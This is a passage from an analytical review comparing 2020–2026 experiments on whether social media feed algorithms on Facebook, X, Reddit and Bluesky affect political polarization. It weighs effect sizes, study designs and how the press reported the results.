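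Meta encouraged the more reassuring reading. Columbia Journalism Review described the company as answering with an emphatic no to the question of whether its algorithms had changed people's political beliefs, although Clegg also wrote in his post that the larger questions were not settled. A year later, in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, Hendrix and Barrett (2024) complained that the studies had led to headlines suggesting worries about Facebook were overblown.

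After Piccardi's paper appeared, headline writers reached the opposite conclusion. Scientific American's online headline for an article in its March 2026 issue said that algorithms "really do create political polarization". El País, as excerpted in Briefly's *Algorithms do widen the divide*, had already made a similar claim. Like Politico's 2023 headline, both generalized from particular changes on particular platforms to algorithms or platforms as a whole.

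Another problem with the newer headlines is that Piccardi's experiment did not test X's algorithm. The control groups had X's own ranking, and the treated groups had the same ranking with hostile posts moved down or added. The results show that seeing more or less of this content affects people's feelings. Piccardi and colleagues think X's ranking probably shows people more of it than another ordering rule would, since political posts got more likes and reposts than other posts, but they did not measure this. Guess and colleagues compared a company's ranking with an alternative, so their experiment tested more directly what an existing algorithm does.

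The El País excerpt also describes the feed as a chronological timeline, but participants used the "For You" feed, which X ranks. A reader who knew about the Meta studies could easily conclude that the two teams had tested the same kind of feed.

Neither Becker nor Scientific American mentions the Meta studies, so readers of either article would not learn that much larger experiments had found no effect on polarization. Becker also writes that the content stayed the same and only the ranking changed, but Piccardi's team inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

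The Decoder describes the results of the Meta research as "mixed" and notes that the company had to approve each change in advance. The main Meta feed experiments all found no significant effect on polarization, though "mixed" is a fair description of earlier research as a whole. The approval rule limited which changes the team could test, but it does not explain why the changes it did test had no detectable effect.

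### What independence from the platform adds

Several readers gave the new result extra weight because X had no part in it. The editor's summary of the paper by Piccardi and colleagues says that working with platforms involves trade-offs that undermine researchers' intellectual autonomy. The first implication Gayo Avello listed was that the study appears to contradict a platform-approved one. By contrast, Clegg had written in 2023 that the outside academics on the Meta studies had "full operational and intellectual independence". The US and Swiss national science foundations and a Stanford grant funded Piccardi's study, according to Scimex.

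Because Piccardi's team worked independently, they had a wider choice of questions and could design a new kind of feed, which Meta had not let its academic partners do. This is a good reason to think the Meta experiments left out some of the changes most likely to have an effect.

Meta's control over which experiments could run is a weaker reason to doubt the results of those it allowed. Even Wagner, who criticized the arrangement, judged the studies trustworthy. A critic who attributes the null results to Meta's influence would need evidence that the company interfered with the data or the analysis, and none has come to light.

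Working without the platform also meant a smaller sample. The Meta project had 23,377 people in the like-minded experiment alone, compared with 727 in the larger of Piccardi's two experiments. If both teams had tested the same change, the Facebook estimate would deserve more weight because it is much more precise.

The larger advantage of independence is that other people can repeat the experiment to check the result. Scientific American reports that Saveski and his coauthors have made their code freely available, so another team could rerun the experiment on X or adapt it to other websites. Allen and Tucker see the method as a middle ground between laboratory studies, which offer control but little realism, and collaborations with platforms, which are realistic but rare.

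Approved researchers can apply to the University of Michigan for data from the Meta experiments, with identifying details removed, to validate the findings. They can look for mistakes in the analysis, but they can't rerun the experiments on Facebook without Meta's cooperation. Piccardi's result is easier to repeat, and it needs repeating more because its confidence intervals almost reach zero.

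## What the experiments of 2026 add

No direct replication of Piccardi's experiment or published reply to it seems to have appeared by December 2026. But three other experiments published that year help show whether a targeted change to a feed has effects that a broad one did not. One ran on X, one on three platforms at once, and one on Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles X.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

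The Meta team could only take the algorithm away from people who already had it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested giving it to people who weren't using it. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier's team recruited users through the survey company YouGov, without X's involvement, and paid each person to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks.

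Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 had been using the algorithmic one. About half of each group switched to the other feed.

Turning on the algorithm moved opinions about policy and current events 0.12 SD to the right (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, people who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

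Turning the algorithm off did not move opinions back. A full reversal would have been a shift of 0.12 SD to the left, but the estimate was 0.02 SD to the right, with a margin of error of about 0.04. The difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

Affective polarization did not change significantly in either direction. On a measure that combined it with self-reported partisanship, the estimates were within 0.004 SD of zero, with margins of error of roughly 0.03 SD. People seldom change their party within seven weeks, so the combined measure could fail to show a small change in affective polarization.

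Gauthier and colleagues tested the broad feed change on X that was missing from the earlier comparison. They and Piccardi studied the same platform a year apart, and only Piccardi's targeted reranking changed feelings toward the other party. This favors content over platform as the explanation. The chronological feed also had only slightly less politics than the algorithmic feed, with political posts making up 46.5% of it compared with 50.2%. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure hostility, so the algorithm may have added few hostile posts or many.

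The comparison has other weaknesses. Piccardi's team ran its experiment during a presidential campaign and recruited only people whose feeds contained a lot of politics, while Gauthier's team accepted anyone who used X at least several times a month.

### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think their results help explain why the Meta team found no effect when it switched people to a chronological feed. X's algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, while the number of liberal accounts they followed did not change significantly. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they already followed, so their chronological feed still showed them many of the same people.

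The team also checked what participants would have seen on a chronological feed at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm on than for people who had never switched. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way beforehand. This is good evidence that the algorithm can affect what appears in a feed it no longer ranks, but the feed data come from only 599 people across the whole experiment.

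Guess had suggested that three months in a chronological feed might not undo the effects of years of use. One possible mechanism is that Facebook's algorithm had influenced which Pages and groups people joined. If so, its effects would have continued in the chronological feed.

However, it has two problems as an explanation of the Meta results on affective polarization. If the algorithm had raised polarization and the effect had then persisted, turning the algorithm on should have raised polarization, at least on X, but it did not. The explanation also does little to account for why Nyhan and colleagues found no effect when they directly cut posts from like-minded accounts.

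Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways their survey missed, such as wanting more control over what they see. They suggest that affective polarization did not change because it rarely shifts over short periods, though they cite Piccardi's experiment as evidence that it can change quickly.

### Five new feeds on three platforms

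The Prosocial Ranking Challenge came closer to testing Piccardi's approach. It began as a contest in which researchers proposed ranking algorithms meant to improve how people get along. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own. Like Piccardi's team, they used a browser extension to alter feeds without the platforms' help.

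The research team includes members of both earlier teams. Andrew Guess and Joshua Tucker had worked on the Meta project, and Martin Saveski and Michael Bernstein on Piccardi's experiment. The team chose two of the algorithms itself. Both used software from Google's Jigsaw unit to score posts, and Jigsaw partly funded them.

The sample was 9,386 adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. The team randomly assigned them to one of the five algorithms or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election, but two algorithms started in early September and three in October, so even by the last survey, in mid-January, people had used them for only three to four months. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, although dropout rates were similar across the groups.

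Stray and colleagues pooled all five algorithms, as they had planned in advance, and found that affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (interval roughly 0.003 to 0.051). Their index combined thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, from a typical value of about 40. This change alone falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

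The team found no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose slightly.

### Is the effect like Piccardi's?

The 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues report and the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment measure different things, although Stray and colleagues describe them as similar and suggest that this line of research may be producing results that replicate. Piccardi and colleagues define their effect as a change in out-party warmth alone. The 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party, which also shrinks when they feel cooler toward their own.

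Lower warmth toward people's own party seems to account for about half of the change in Stray and colleagues' index. When they separated its two sides, warmth toward the other party rose by 0.025 SD and warmth toward people's own party fell by 0.028 SD. Neither change was significant on its own. If the change in the thermometer gap divided in the same way, out-party warmth rose by about 0.7 degrees, a third of Piccardi's estimate. In standard deviations, the rise is about a quarter to a third of his.

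The comparison with history also depends on the measure used. Stray and colleagues equate 1.5 degrees with about two and a half years of rising polarization, at 0.6 degrees a year. By Cunningham's figure, their 0.027 SD equals only about one year of rising polarization.

A smaller effect does not contradict Piccardi's result, because participants used the new feeds for much less time. They averaged about three minutes a day on X on the computers the extension covered, and eight or nine minutes across all three platforms. The average includes people who did not use every platform. Piccardi's participants spent more than 40 minutes a day on X.

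The Challenge also put a question about the other party into people's feeds, as Piccardi had. The answers showed no significant effect, but there were so few that the margin of error was equivalent to about nine degrees on a 100-point scale, far too wide to confirm or contradict his result.

### Is it larger than the effects Meta's experiments could have missed?

Nyhan and colleagues could expect to detect effects as small as 0.019 SD, so they would probably have noticed one of 0.027 SD. But their result does not rule out an effect of that size, because 0.027 SD is within even the tighter limit of about 0.04 SD. The Challenge therefore does not show that its feeds did better than downranking like-minded sources on Facebook. The true effects could be nearly equal or, in relative terms, very different.

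The Meta project's deactivation experiment became known for finding no effect and the Challenge for finding one, though their estimates are nearly the same. The Meta estimate for leaving Facebook was 0.031 SD, slightly larger than the Challenge's, but it was not significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes. The Challenge's pooled result has a p-value of about 0.02, which means that if the feeds had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 50. The Challenge team had named ten primary outcomes, so a similar adjustment would probably have made its result nonsignificant as well.

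In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a blog post about the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's results, Stray says the difference from the Meta studies most likely comes from the algorithms tested. He also expects a larger effect if a platform adopted one of the new feeds for everyone, because the feed would reach phones, people who became less polarized would share less polarizing material, and creators would have a reason to post differently. The last point is close to Munger's argument about incentives. All three points are reasonable, but the experiment could not test them.

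### Which posts have to change?

The results for the five algorithms do not fully match the distinction between targeted and broad changes. In the table, "bridging" posts are those likely to appeal across party lines. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | What it did | Affective polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
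| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Raised posts showing compassion or reasoning; lowered insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing compassion or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
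| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |

The closest match to Piccardi's method is Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic. It lowered polarization significantly, while the version that only raised bridging posts did not. But Stray and colleagues acknowledge that the two results are not statistically distinguishable, so the difference could easily be due to chance rather than to moving hostile posts down.

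The Add News algorithm fits the targeted explanation less well. It chose posts by their source, regardless of how hostile or friendly they were, and matched them to topics in the user's feed. It also left hostile posts in place. This makes it closer to a broad feed change. News made up no more than 15% of what people saw, yet the effect was as large as that of the algorithm that moved toxic posts down.

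An earlier field experiment by Levy gives the result some support. When people subscribed on Facebook to news outlets with opposing political views, the gap between their ratings of the two parties narrowed by about one degree. However, the Meta experiment that removed reshares cut political news by more than half without a detectable effect on polarization. Adding reliable news may have a different effect from removing a mix of reliable and unreliable news, but neither experiment shows why.

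Diverse Approval's small effect is also hard to explain if removing hostility is what matters. It replaced posts about political and social issues in the main feed, up to the first 50 or so, which should have removed most hostile political posts, yet its estimated effect was the smallest of the five. The team never systematically checked the AI model that judged whether posts would interest both parties, so some replacements may have been poor. The margin of error is also about 0.035 SD, so the true effect could be as large as that of Add News.

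In *Another algorithm is possible*, Tom Stafford draws a stronger conclusion from the table than it can support. He notes that all five estimates point toward less polarization, and infers that the platforms' default feeds tend to polarize people and that most alternatives would be better. But researchers had designed or chosen all five alternatives in the hope of improving something, so the results are weak evidence about alternatives in general. The chronological feed, an obvious alternative, did not significantly lower polarization on Facebook in 2020 or on X in 2023.

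The effect may depend on the platform as well as the posts. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X before the experiment, the pooled effect fell from 0.027 to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. This fits Allen and Tucker's warning about generalizing across platforms, but it is weak evidence because the smaller sample also made the estimate less precise.

### Time on the platforms and users' experience

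Stray and colleagues report that their feeds reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but increased time on X by 0.32, about a tenth of the average. In Piccardi's experiment, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X, so the two experiments had opposite effects on use of the platform.

The headline increase in time on X probably describes the two bridging algorithms, not all five. All three headline figures match the supplement's figures for those two alone to within a thousandth of a minute. A simple average of all five gives an increase on X of only 0.13 minutes, and Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute.

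Stray says he does not know why the platforms differed. Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that a calmer feed was a relief, and that Facebook had not become as infuriating.

People also reported a slightly worse experience. An index of four questions, on topics such as meaningful connections and content that was bad for the world, fell by 0.038 SD. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. A company that wanted to reduce polarization without worsening its users' experience would have more reason to choose Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which had no significant effect on the index and raised time on X by about 16%.

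### Assigned feeds on Bluesky

William Brady of Northwestern University led the third experiment, published in *Nature* in May as *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers could write the algorithms themselves. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 election and randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity," downranked toxic posts and posts by people who post unusually often.

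According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-based feed on Bluesky showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterward. People using it also came to think there was more hostility between the parties. The diversified feed showed fewer toxic posts than the engagement-based feed, and after the election people enjoyed Bluesky more with it.

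Affective polarization is different from what people think others feel. The researchers asked participants to rate the other party on a feeling thermometer and used nine further questions to measure hostility toward it, but treated both as exploratory outcomes. Northwestern's account gives results only for the hostility people perceived in others. Participants' views on six policy issues, including abortion and gun control, became neither more nor less extreme.

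The Bluesky results also show that switching to a chronological feed can raise or lower people's exposure to politics, depending on the platform. On Bluesky, the chronological feed contained much less politics than the engagement-based one. On X in 2023 it contained slightly less, and on Facebook in 2020 it contained more.
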